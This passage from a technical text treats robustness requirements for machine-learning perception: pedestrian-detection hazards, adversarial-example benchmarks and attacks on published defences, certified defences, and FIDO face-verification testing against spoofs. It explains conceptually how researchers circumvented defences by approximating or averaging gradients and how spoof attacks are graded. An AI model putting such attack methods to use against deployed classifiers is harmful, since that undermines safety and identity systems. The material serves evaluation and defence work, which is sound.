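A hazard analysis that starts from outcomes can miss the disturbances that cause them. SMIRK's engineers easily identified "missed pedestrian" as a hazard, but the requirements to cope with pedestrians of any size and appearance came later, when reviewers inspected the specification line by line. Those were the requirements that the child and the construction worker tested. ISO 21448, the standard the team followed for hazards, also leaves out deliberate attacks. The pose requirement covers only upright pedestrians, so it excludes someone who has fallen in the road.

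Lists of causes, such as the image checklist Hu and colleagues used or the 108 everyday camera situations Shahbeigi and colleagues combined in 2025, make such omissions less likely but cannot rule them out. In a doctoral dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection, Feifel (2025) also starts from the problem that changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose weaknesses in the network, and asks for a structured safety argument based on verifiable evidence.

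The ratings in a hazard analysis also depend on assumptions about people. SMIRK's team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That rating may be too generous, because an emergency brake is most useful when the driver has not seen the pedestrian. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) studies a driverless regional train, where machine learning has to take over tasks such as spotting obstacles on the track. With no driver to correct a miss, the same detector would need a stricter limit.

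For the same reason, human sight can be too low a standard. Drivers hit pedestrians in the dark, in glare and in heavy rain partly because they cannot see them, and a requirement that stops where people begin to fail does not cover those conditions. A system with radar may be able to do better. The experiment lowers the standard further because it shows people each picture for only a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch the road continuously. Hu and colleagues set the time limit to make the comparison with a machine fair, but that fairness has no bearing on a pedestrian's safety.

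A target based on human sight can also be too strict. People recognised cars about as well as before when photographs were blurred to a score of up to 0.98, close to the maximum. Building a camera to match them may cost more than making the car slow down when its view deteriorates. Hu and colleagues concede that their requirement may seem too hard. They suggest that a model might meet it if trained on images from the whole range that people can handle, but leave that to future work.

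Hu and colleagues' measure of accuracy also suits braking poorly because it counts a missed car and a false detection as equal errors. SMIRK's hazard analysis separates the two because they cause different harm and the driver can correct only one of them. Hu and colleagues also draw the severity of each change at random from a uniform range, so their scores don't measure how often a system would fail on any particular road. They note that heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics.

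The two methods can be combined because they set different parts of a requirement. If SMIRK's team wanted to add fog to the operating conditions, it could ask people to look for pedestrians in foggy images from the car's own camera, at distances up to 80 metres, and find the value of Δ at which people begin to miss pedestrians. The software would then have to stay within separate limits for misses and false alarms, for each kind of pedestrian and in all fog up to that value. The team would set those limits based on the hazards and how often the car meets fog. For thicker fog, the team could set a target for the radar and camera together, or exclude such fog from the operating conditions and show that the car can detect when it has left those conditions.

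## Image classifiers: a fixed limit on the size of the attack

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually require the label to stay correct under every change that alters no pixel by more than a set amount. They use the same amount for every classifier so that they can compare results. They don't usually base the requirement on hazards, as SMIRK's engineers did, or on human sight, as Hu and colleagues did.

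The most popular version of this test uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs that each show one of ten kinds of thing, such as a cat or a lorry. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker may usually raise or lower each number by up to 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, which is about 3% of the range. People can hardly see a change of that size.

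### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Write δ for the change to an image and δᵢ for the change to one of its numbers, on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1. Researchers measure the size of δ in two main ways:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, and ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

The 8/255 limit applies to ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single number. The other measure, ‖δ‖₂, is the straight-line distance between the two images. A limit on ‖δ‖₂ lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the usual limit on ‖δ‖∞ is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers chose such limits so that the right label should stay the same after any permitted change. The limits do not depend on what the classifier is for.

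Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. It equals 1 − q, where q is the worst-case failure rate. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so an image the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure.

Nobody can measure this share by trying every change. Even if each number in the image can move only in whole steps, it has 17 possible values, so a single CIFAR-10 image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means no known method stays fast as the network grows.

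Testers therefore attack the classifier, most often with projected gradient descent. The attack uses a loss, a score that rises as the classifier moves away from the right label. It computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the image's 3,072 numbers, and moves every number a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a number is now more than 8 steps from its original value, the attack moves it back to the limit. It repeats this perhaps a hundred times and succeeds if the label changes.

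If the attack makes the classifier mislabel 40 out of 100 images, robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 60%. It could be lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the other 60. A developer who tests their own classifier with a weak attack therefore gets a higher score.

### How published defences failed

A defence can stop a gradient attack by making the gradient useless, while the images that fool the classifier remain as close to the originals as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem, called obfuscated gradients, in nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but had not proved it for any of them. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients,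 and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for the attacker.

The attackers adapted each attack to the way the defence hid the gradient. Some defences passed the image through a filter that had no usable gradient. The attackers still ran the image through the filter, but computed the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. Because the filter's output resembled its input, this gradient was accurate enough for the attack to work. Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it. A gradient from one run was therefore misleading, so the attackers averaged gradients over many runs. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others.

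The two defences that did not hide their gradients used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked images. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at the 8/255 limit. Stronger attacks have since lowered its accuracy to 44.04%, a small drop compared with the collapse of the other defences.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses. Another is that the attack still fails on some images when the tester removes the size limit, although an attacker who can change an image completely should always succeed. They warned that some cases might show none of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had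 nevertheless begun to treat a defence without these signs as sound.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They had picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail. It is still strong evidence against trusting developers' own tests, because the developers of almost all 13 had tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that had broken another defence without changing it to fit their own.

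One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals survive, so the loss jumps and its gradient at any one point is little use to an attacker. The defence's developers claimed 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for a network that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and followed that average for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The network would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

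Another defence was designed to detect attacked images instead of labelling them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected any whose scores shifted too much, since images from standard attacks tend to react unusually to noise. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector every time by making each attacked image produce the same scores as an ordinary photograph from a different category, and by making those scores stable under noise.

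Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single method would have worked on all 13 defences. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

### A common test

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so researchers also wanted an easier, faster test that anyone could run in the same way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. The tester doesn't have to choose any settings, which removes the risk of choosing them badly.

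Croce and Hein first repaired two weaknesses in projected gradient descent. The standard attack moves by the same distance at every step, and a poor choice of distance can make the attack fail. Their version starts with large steps and, at fixed checkpoints, halves the step size if progress has stalled. Each time it does so, it returns to the most damaging image found so far. The second weakness is that the usual loss depends on the classifier's confidence. If a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by a thousand, every label stays the same, but the confidence gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so the multiplication cancels out.

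AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Two are versions of the improved gradient attack. Another looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the network's scores for up to 5,000 trial images, so it can still work when a defence hides the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

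Croce and colleagues then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. They run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They exclude three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradient is zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. AutoAttack displays a warning when its result may be unreliable, and anyone can submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard lists each classifier's AutoAttack score and its lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

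### The leaderboard in 2026

These are some of the entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 limit, as it stood in April 2026:

| Classifier | Rank | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images (2024) | 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 2 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
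| Network with a "neural ODE" block (2021) | 16 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training (2018) | 79 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Small network trained for proof (2020) | 92 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| A k-Winners-Take-All network (2020) | 94 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 99 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best result has risen by nearly 30 points since 2018, but an attacker can still make the leading classifier mislabel at least 26% of images with changes that people barely notice. No entry is newer than 2024.

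The second row shows why a standard test needs adaptive attacks alongside it. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished network that flattens small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack alone it would rank first. A later attack got around the operation by approximating its gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done with filters, and cut the score to 73.10%. On another CIFAR-10 network listed with MeanSparse, the same kind of attack lowered the score from 72.08% to 68.94%. RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, shows a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%. All three MeanSparse versions now score below the networks they were meant to improve. It is less clear whether MeanSparse weakened those networks, because every figure is only an upper bound and testers have tried different attacks on different entries.

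Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, nonetheless calls the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, because he ranks classifiers by AutoAttack alone. He mainly studies how much accuracy robust classifiers lose on unaltered images, comparing 186 classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary networks that had no adversarial training. Where he had a figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust classifiers were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

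These averages include many old classifiers, and Bunzel took the figures for ordinary networks from other people's work, which used different training methods. The best classifiers on the leaderboard may lose less accuracy. The leading one is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the leaderboard's own example of ordinary training, but it is a much larger network trained on far more data. Ordinary training with a similar network and as much data might widen the gap again. A buyer should set a minimum for accuracy on unaltered images as well as for robust accuracy, since training for robustness can lower the accuracy that most users will notice.

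The common test sets the disturbances and the metric, but no pass mark. A classifier with 73.71% ranks first, but nobody has said whether that score is good enough for any particular use. The test also leaves readers to estimate the sampling error. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a score near 74% could easily shift by about 0.9 points in either direction on a new set of the same size, even with the same attack.

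### Proof instead of attack

A proof shows that no permitted change can alter the label a network gives a particular image, so the share of images with both a proof and the right label is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the small network in the table, that share is 32.24% of the test images. The best known attack leaves the network with 32.64% accuracy, which is an upper bound, so only 40 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. The drawback is that the network mislabels more than half of unaltered images.

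Exact verification checks a network's own arithmetic. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. Once a program fixes which units are passing signals on, the rest of the network is a linear calculation that standard methods can check exactly. But 50 units that could go either way give about 10¹⁵ combinations, although a good program can rule out many at once. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes several early programs of this kind, including Reluplex, which extends a classic method for solving linear problems to these units.

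Croce and colleagues say that exact methods do not scale to large enough networks. Faster methods enclose all the network's possible outputs in a simpler, larger region. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in that region, the proof succeeds. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may still be robust. These methods often underestimate robustness by a wide margin unless the developer trained the network with the proof in mind, as the developers of the small network in the table did.

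### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's internal arithmetic altogether, so it also works for large networks. It replaces a single classification with a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. The developer chooses a noise level σ and usually trains the network on noisy images so that it can cope with them.
2. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The label with the most votes wins.
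3. To obtain a guarantee, a tester uses one batch of noisy copies to pick the leading label and a fresh batch to count how often the network gives it. From that count, the tester computes p, a lower confidence bound on the probability of the label under noise.
4. If p is above one half, the vote's label cannot change for any δ with ‖δ‖₂ smaller than R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise the tester gives no guarantee.

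Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula holds because an attacker can only move the centre of the noise. The noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the attacked image, so a label that is very common among the first cannot suddenly become rare among the second. Whatever the network's design, the label's share falls no further than it would if the network gave that label on one side of a flat boundary and the attack moved the copies straight towards it. In that worst case, the share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. In the example, it falls from 90% to about 74% when the attack has length 0.32, and to 50% at 0.64.

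The number of copies limits the radius, just as the number of tests limits a claim about a failure rate. If 29 copies all receive the same label, the tester can claim p = 0.9 with 95% confidence. With 299 matching labels, the tester can claim p = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16. Even 100,000 matching labels give a radius of only about 2.0. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise, so p falls, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls too.

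The guarantee covers only the vote, not a single run of the network. The formula also assumes a vote over unlimited copies of the image, so a real system with a limited number can occasionally pick the wrong label. Voting also takes a lot of computation. SMIRK had to process ten images a second, so with 1,000 copies of each it would need 10,000 network runs a second.

The proof rules out a change of label, but the original label may be wrong, so a tester has to check it against the right answer before counting the image towards robust accuracy. The 95% confidence applies to each image separately, so up to about 5% of a large set of guarantees could overstate p. A tester who wants fewer errors can ask for 99.9% confidence, which requires more copies or smaller radii.

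The measure of distance also matters. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a ‖δ‖₂ of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers every change of up to about 3/255 per number, well short of the usual limit of 8/255. To cover 8/255 with σ = 0.5, p would have to reach about 0.99975, which takes roughly 12,000 unanimous copies. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to 0.4/255 per number.

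Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences, including randomised smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. They were comparing a proven minimum accuracy for the provable defences with a measured accuracy for adversarial training, which a better attack could still lower. A buyer who needs a result that will hold against attacks not yet invented may reasonably prefer a lower but proven score.

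### Blur, noise and weather

Most ordinary disturbances are far larger than the attack limit. Brightening an image by a tenth of the range changes every pixel value by about 25 on the 0–255 scale, three times the limit of 8. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a CIFAR-10 image a ‖δ‖₂ of about 5.5, against a limit of 0.5. A proof at the usual limits does not cover either change.

RobustBench therefore keeps separate leaderboards for common corruptions, where the score is the classifier's average accuracy over all types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C uses a different score, the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption, it divides the classifier's total error across all severities by AlexNet's, then averages these ratios over all types and multiplies by 100. Because both scores are averages, they can hide a weakness on one type of corruption.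 A classifier with half of AlexNet's errors on blur and one and a half times its errors on fog would score 100 on those two types, the same as AlexNet, although the difference would matter to a carmaker.

Evidence is mixed on whether robustness to small attacks carries over to ordinary changes in an image. Adversarial Logit Pairing helped against common corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, but Berghoff and colleagues' two traffic-sign networks coped similarly with ordinary changes and very differently with small attacks. Robustness to one kind of attack also does not fully carry over to others. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier research in which training only against attacks limited by ‖δ‖∞ gave only partial protection against attacks limited by other measures of size.

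Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two measures that use different comparisons. Effective robustness compares a classifier's accuracy on disturbed images with the accuracy expected from its results on clean images, based on a large set of other models. Relative robustness compares the classifier's accuracy on disturbed images before and after the developer tried to improve it.

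Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network labels 95% of clear photographs and 75% of foggy ones correctly, and that adversarial training changes these figures to 87% and 72%. If ordinary networks with 87% accuracy on clear photographs usually get 65% in fog, the effective robustness is +7 points and the relative robustness is −3. A researcher could fairly report that adversarial training had made the network more robust to fog than expected, but a driver in fog would still be better off with the original network. A requirement for fog should therefore set a minimum accuracy in fog and test it directly.

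### Does the limit describe a real attacker?

The main criticism of the pixel limit is that few attackers work within it. Someone who wants to fool a road-sign reader cannot set every pixel in the car's camera, but can put a sticker on the sign, which changes only a few pixels but by far more than 8 steps. Someone who uploads a banned picture to a website can control every pixel, but has no reason to keep the changes invisible if cropping the picture or adding a border also gets it past the filter. Ben Braiek and Khomh similarly distinguish between adding sunglasses and slightly distorting the pixels in face detection.

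Dreossi and colleagues define a failure as an altered input that belongs to a set of allowed inputs, lies within a distance limit of the original, and changes the model's behaviour by a stated amount. The pixel requirement relies on the distance limit and barely restricts which images are allowed within it. A requirement for the sign reader could instead allow only images that a sticker of a given size could produce, seen from realistic distances and angles. The size of the pixel change would then matter very little.

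Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and mention research on other limits, such as limits on shifts in colour or position, that may match human perception better. They defend the existing limit partly because it is simple and widely studied, which makes it possible to compare many classifiers in the same way. The history of broken defences supports this. Without an agreed limit, the developers of a broken defence could always reply that the attack had changed the image too much.

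Whether a classifier must pass the pixel test to meet the real requirement depends on the attacker. If the attacker can make every change within the small limit, the worst-case failure rate under the real threat is at least as high as under that limit, so a classifier that fails the pixel test also fails the real requirement. This applies to the person who uploads pictures and knows how the filter works. The person with the sticker cannot make most of those changes, so a classifier could fail the pixel test and still withstand every sticker. Passing the pixel test proves little in either case, because both attackers can make changes beyond the limit.

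The test gives the attacker full access to the network, which can also be more than a real attacker would have. An outsider may have only a few hundred tries and no copy of the network. A developer who relies on these limits should state them in the threat model and consider what happens if the network leaks or if attacks on a similar network also work on this one.

### Probabilistic robustness

Between the average over random disturbances and the demand that no permitted change should ever cause an error, a tester can set a limit on errors for each image. Let

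r(x) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn at random from the permitted changes.

An image passes if r(x) is at most a chosen tolerance κ, such as 0.1%. The score is the share of images that pass. If κ is zero, the rule is practically the same as the worst-case requirement. The average of r(x) over all images is the ordinary failure rate p for the same random changes.

An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every image fails one time in a hundred, or that one image in a hundred always fails. Setting the limit for each image separately distinguishes the two cases. A camera that takes several pictures with independent noise would probably recover from an error in the first case, but in the second it would keep making the same mistake, as SMIRK did once it had rejected a pedestrian as unfamiliar.

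The test needs no attack. If 2,995 random changes to an image cause no errors, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that r(x) ≤ 0.1% for that image. Testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way would take about 30 million runs. The test uses no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot distort the result. Stronger attacks developed later do not invalidate the statistical bound either, provided that the changes the model encounters in use follow the distribution used in the test.

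An attacker breaks that condition. Consider a linear classifier whose weights on the 3,072 numbers are all equal in size, some positive and some negative, and whose label an attacker can flip by moving every number 0.8/255 in the worst direction, a tenth of the usual limit. Random changes of up to the full 8/255 mostly cancel out. To flip the label, their sum would have to be 9.6 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens less than once in 10²¹ tries. The classifier would therefore pass with almost any κ, even though an attacker with access to the network could fool it at once.

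Probabilistic robustness therefore suits sensor noise, vibration and other disturbances that nobody chooses, as long as the team can say how often each one occurs. It does not limit the errors someone can find by searching for them.

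## Face recognition: certification against impostors and everyday error

Someone opening a bank account online may have to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, so that software can check whether both show the same person. In poor light, the software may reject the right customer. An impostor may try to fool it with a photograph, video or mask of somebody else. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, certifies such software. Unlike the leaderboards for image classifiers, its programme sets pass limits for both everyday errors and attacks.

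The limits described here come from version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists that version as active, but FIDO has also drawn up a stricter version 5.0. The new version requires more people in the tests for the higher of two certification levels and lowers the limits on false acceptance and false rejection, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). FIDO wants its requirements to agree more closely with guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, which call for independent evaluation of biometric systems.

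The methods for testing with fakes come from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3*. The 2017 edition, which a 2023 edition has replaced, covers how to measure and report resistance to fakes at the sensor, but not the security of the whole system. FIDO sets its own pass limits.

### Three error rates at one threshold

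The software scores how similar two faces are and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. An attempt ends when the software accepts or rejects, which should take no more than 30 seconds and may involve several selfies. FIDO limits three rates:

- The *false rejection rate* is the share of attempts by the right person that the software rejects.
- The *false acceptance rate* is the share of attempts by a stranger that it accepts, when the stranger makes no effort to look like the person on the document.
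- The *impostor attack presentation accept rate*, or IAPAR, is the share of attempts with a fake, such as a photograph or a mask of the right person, that it accepts. This is an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the attacker reaches their goal.

FIDO warns that the false acceptance rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. The supplier chooses the threshold, and the laboratory keeps it fixed for all three measurements. Otherwise a supplier could use a strict threshold against impostors and a lenient one for customers.

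| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the tests of false rejection and acceptance | 25 | 100 |
| False acceptance rate | below 1% | below 1 in 3,000 |
| False rejection rate, using a photograph of the document | below 7% | below 7% |
| False rejection rate, using the digital image stored in the document | below 7% | below 5% |
| People in the test with fakes | 15 | 15 |
| IAPAR for each type of fake | at most 7% | at most 7% |
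| IAPAR for all types together | at most 4% | at most 4% |

The test with fakes is the same at both levels, so a buyer who insists on Level 2 gets no extra assurance against masks or videos.

A Level 1 system can pass the laboratory's test while accepting nearly one stranger in a hundred. FIDO therefore requires the supplier to provide its own data supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, and the laboratory compares this data with its test results. The requirements contradict each other on whether a Level 2 supplier must do the same.

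### What 25 people can show

At Level 1, each of the 25 people makes ten attempts to verify their own identity, with changes in lighting, pose or expression. To measure false acceptance without anyone posing as an impostor, the laboratory compares each person's stored selfies with everyone else's document photographs. This gives up to 6,000 comparisons at Level 1 and 99,000 at Level 2.

The results are not independent, because the software may reject the same person all ten times. FIDO allows for this by bootstrapping. To estimate false rejection, a program draws 25 people at random from the original 25, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws from each person's attempts in the same way and calculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, and the system passes if at least 80% of the rates are below the limit. The method for false acceptance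 also redraws the document photographs.

If the test produces no errors, every bootstrap sample also has an error rate of zero, so the laboratory uses 1.61/n as the confidence bound instead. At that true error rate, there is about a 20% chance that n independent tests show no error. With 25 people and no false rejections, the bound is 6.4%, just inside the 7% limit. This is cautious because it counts people rather than their 250 attempts. For false acceptance, FIDO counts the 300 possible pairs of people, which gives a bound of 0.54%. This is less cautious because the pairs involve only 25 faces, and one person who looks like many others could affect 24 pairs.

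FIDO's confidence level of 80% is also lower than the 95% in the traffic-sign example. A system exactly at the limit has roughly a one in five chance of passing, instead of one in twenty. At 95% confidence, testing 25 people without an error would support a limit no lower than about 11%. FIDO expects suppliers to aim well below the limits to avoid failing by chance. Careful suppliers probably will, but a buyer could still get a weak product that passed by chance.

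### Fakes graded by the attacker's effort

FIDO's threat model assumes that the attacker can easily get hold of the product and has only public knowledge of how it works. FIDO grades fakes by the time, skill and equipment they require and by how hard it is to obtain images of the victim. A fake moves up a level if even one of these factors is demanding.

| Level of effort | Time and skill | What the attacker needs from the victim | Examples of fakes |
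|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill | A photograph, for example from social media | Printed photograph, photograph on a screen, simple deepfake based on one photograph |
| B | Up to a week, some proficiency | A video or a high-quality photograph | Video on a screen, paper mask, simple deepfake based on several images or a video |
| C | More than a week, expert skill | A high-quality photograph or the shape of the face | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, advanced deepfake |

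The laboratory chooses six types of fake from level A and eight from level B, and the FIDO secretariat approves the choice. The laboratory then makes one fake of each type for each of the 15 people, 210 in all, and tries each one ten times. This gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 altogether. Certification requires no tests at level C, so a certificate provides no direct evidence about silicone masks or the best deepfakes. Laboratories test more types than the international standard recommends. Its part on mobile devices, ISO/IEC (2024), raised the recommended minimum from three types to six and included FIDO's requirements.

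A laboratory could make a weak system look strong by using poor fakes. FIDO therefore requires the laboratory to check each fake first, for instance by confirming that a different face recognition system, with no defence against fakes, accepts it as the right person. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who works on FIDO's certification, told a FIDO conference in 2026 that most of the fakes in existing deepfake benchmark datasets did not match the person they were supposed to imitate, Biometric Update reported. A system might reject such a fake simply because it shows the wrong face.

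The test is also easier to pass because the laboratory must tell the supplier well in advance how it will make the fakes and from what materials, so the supplier can prepare for those types. SMIRK's final tests, by contrast, used pedestrians that the team had held back. FIDO partly compensates by requiring the laboratory to tailor four of the eight level B types to the product's technology. This brings the test closer to an adaptive attack, though the attacker still has no inside knowledge.

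### A separate limit for each type of fake

FIDO's main safeguard against a misleading average is that the software must meet the 7% limit on every type of fake. With 150 attempts per type, it may accept at most ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system accepts one attempt with each of 13 types but 45 attempts with a video shown on a tablet:

| Type of fake | Attempts | Accepted | IAPAR | Limit | Result |
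|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 13 other types | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 7% | Pass |
| Video on a tablet | 150 | 45 | 30% | 7% | Fail |
| All 14 types together | 2,100 | 58 | 2.8% | 4% | Pass |

The overall figure of 2.8% would describe the risk only if attackers chose among the 14 types at random. An attacker who finds out about the tablet will use it every time and succeed in 30% of attempts. FIDO allows a user at most five attempts, but if these were independent, the attacker would still get in 83% of the time. Even a system certified at the 7% limit would let an attacker in about 30% of the time over five such attempts.

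FIDO was once more lenient. A draft from January 2018 required an IAPAR below 20% for five of six level A attack types and three of four level B types, and below 50% for the remaining type at each level. A system could therefore pass even if one attack type at each level succeeded almost half the time. Version 2.0 lowered the limit to 7% in 2020. FIDO later added a 15% tier for the biometric sensors in phones and other sign-in devices, but the face verification programme it launched in May 2024 (FIDO Alliance, 2024) has no such tier.

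The 4% limit on all types together can fail a system that stays within each separate limit. A system that accepted ten attempts with every type would do so, but its total of 140 would be well over the 84 that FIDO allows. The requirements are inconsistent about a total of exactly 84. One passage requires less than 4%, while a note allows 84 out of 2,100, which is exactly 4%.

The separate limits work only if the types differ enough. FIDO lets a laboratory count photographs printed on two models of printer, or shown on two models of phone, as different types, so six level A types could be six versions of much the same fake. The main protection against this is approval by the secretariat. The limit also averages over people. A system that accepted all ten attempts with one person's mask and none with the other 14 people's masks would pass, even though it would not protect that person against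 a mask.

FIDO applies no confidence rule to the results with fakes. A system with a true acceptance rate of 10% for one type of fake would have about an 11% chance of passing on that type, even if all 150 attempts were independent. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists an IAPAR of 0.00% for iProov Dynamic Liveness, a Level 1 product certified under version 4.0. If the 150 attempts for each type were independent, a score of zero would show with 95% confidence that the true rate for that type is below 2%. If the ten attempts with each fake tend to give the same result, the evidence is closer to 15 independent tests, and the bound rises to 18%.

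### Turning away the right person

Software that rejected everybody would accept no strangers and no fakes, so it would meet every limit except the one on false rejection. Similarly, a language model that refused every request would fail only the limit on refusing legitimate requests. Raising the threshold has a similar but milder effect, since it tends to reject more impostors and more customers.

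FIDO's rules for failed captures show why a system must meet the limits on both kinds of error. If the camera software cannot get a usable image of a fake, the laboratory counts the attack as unsuccessful, because the impostor did not get in. If none of the selfies in an attempt gives a usable image of the right person, the laboratory counts a false rejection. A system whose camera never worked would therefore meet the IAPAR limit, with a rate of 0%, but fail the false rejection limit, with a rate of 100%.

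The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 combines the two kinds of error, accepting fakes and rejecting customers, in a single measure, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains. A system that rejects everyone scores badly on this measure, but a buyer still needs to see both rates. Two systems might get the same score even though one mostly accepts fakes and the other mostly rejects customers, and these errors harm different people to different degrees.

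Suppose 100,000 genuine customers and 1,000 impostors with fakes apply to a bank in a year, each making one attempt. A system at the 7% limits would reject 7,000 customers and accept up to 70 impostors. A stricter threshold might halve the number of impostors the system accepts, preventing up to 35 frauds, but raise the false rejection rate by two percentage points, rejecting 2,000 more customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a fraud and on what the bank offers the people it rejects. FIDO sets the same limits for every use, so the bank cannot rely on them to make this decision.

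The laboratory's test probably understates how often real customers would be rejected. Its volunteers are all adults, can practise beforehand and are motivated to succeed. FIDO does not necessarily require tests in environments that make false rejections more likely. If the system cannot register someone after three tries, the laboratory reports the failure and recruits another person. The false rejection rate excludes people who could not register, and FIDO's table of limits does not cover these failures.

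A low average false rejection rate can also hide a high rate in one group. FIDO offers an optional extra evaluation that requires a rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. It raises the minimum number of people tested to 245, so that each group has at least 50. The evaluation covers only one attribute at a time, so a system could pass for older people, for women and for people with dark skin but still falsely reject many older women with dark skin.

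### Video that bypasses the camera

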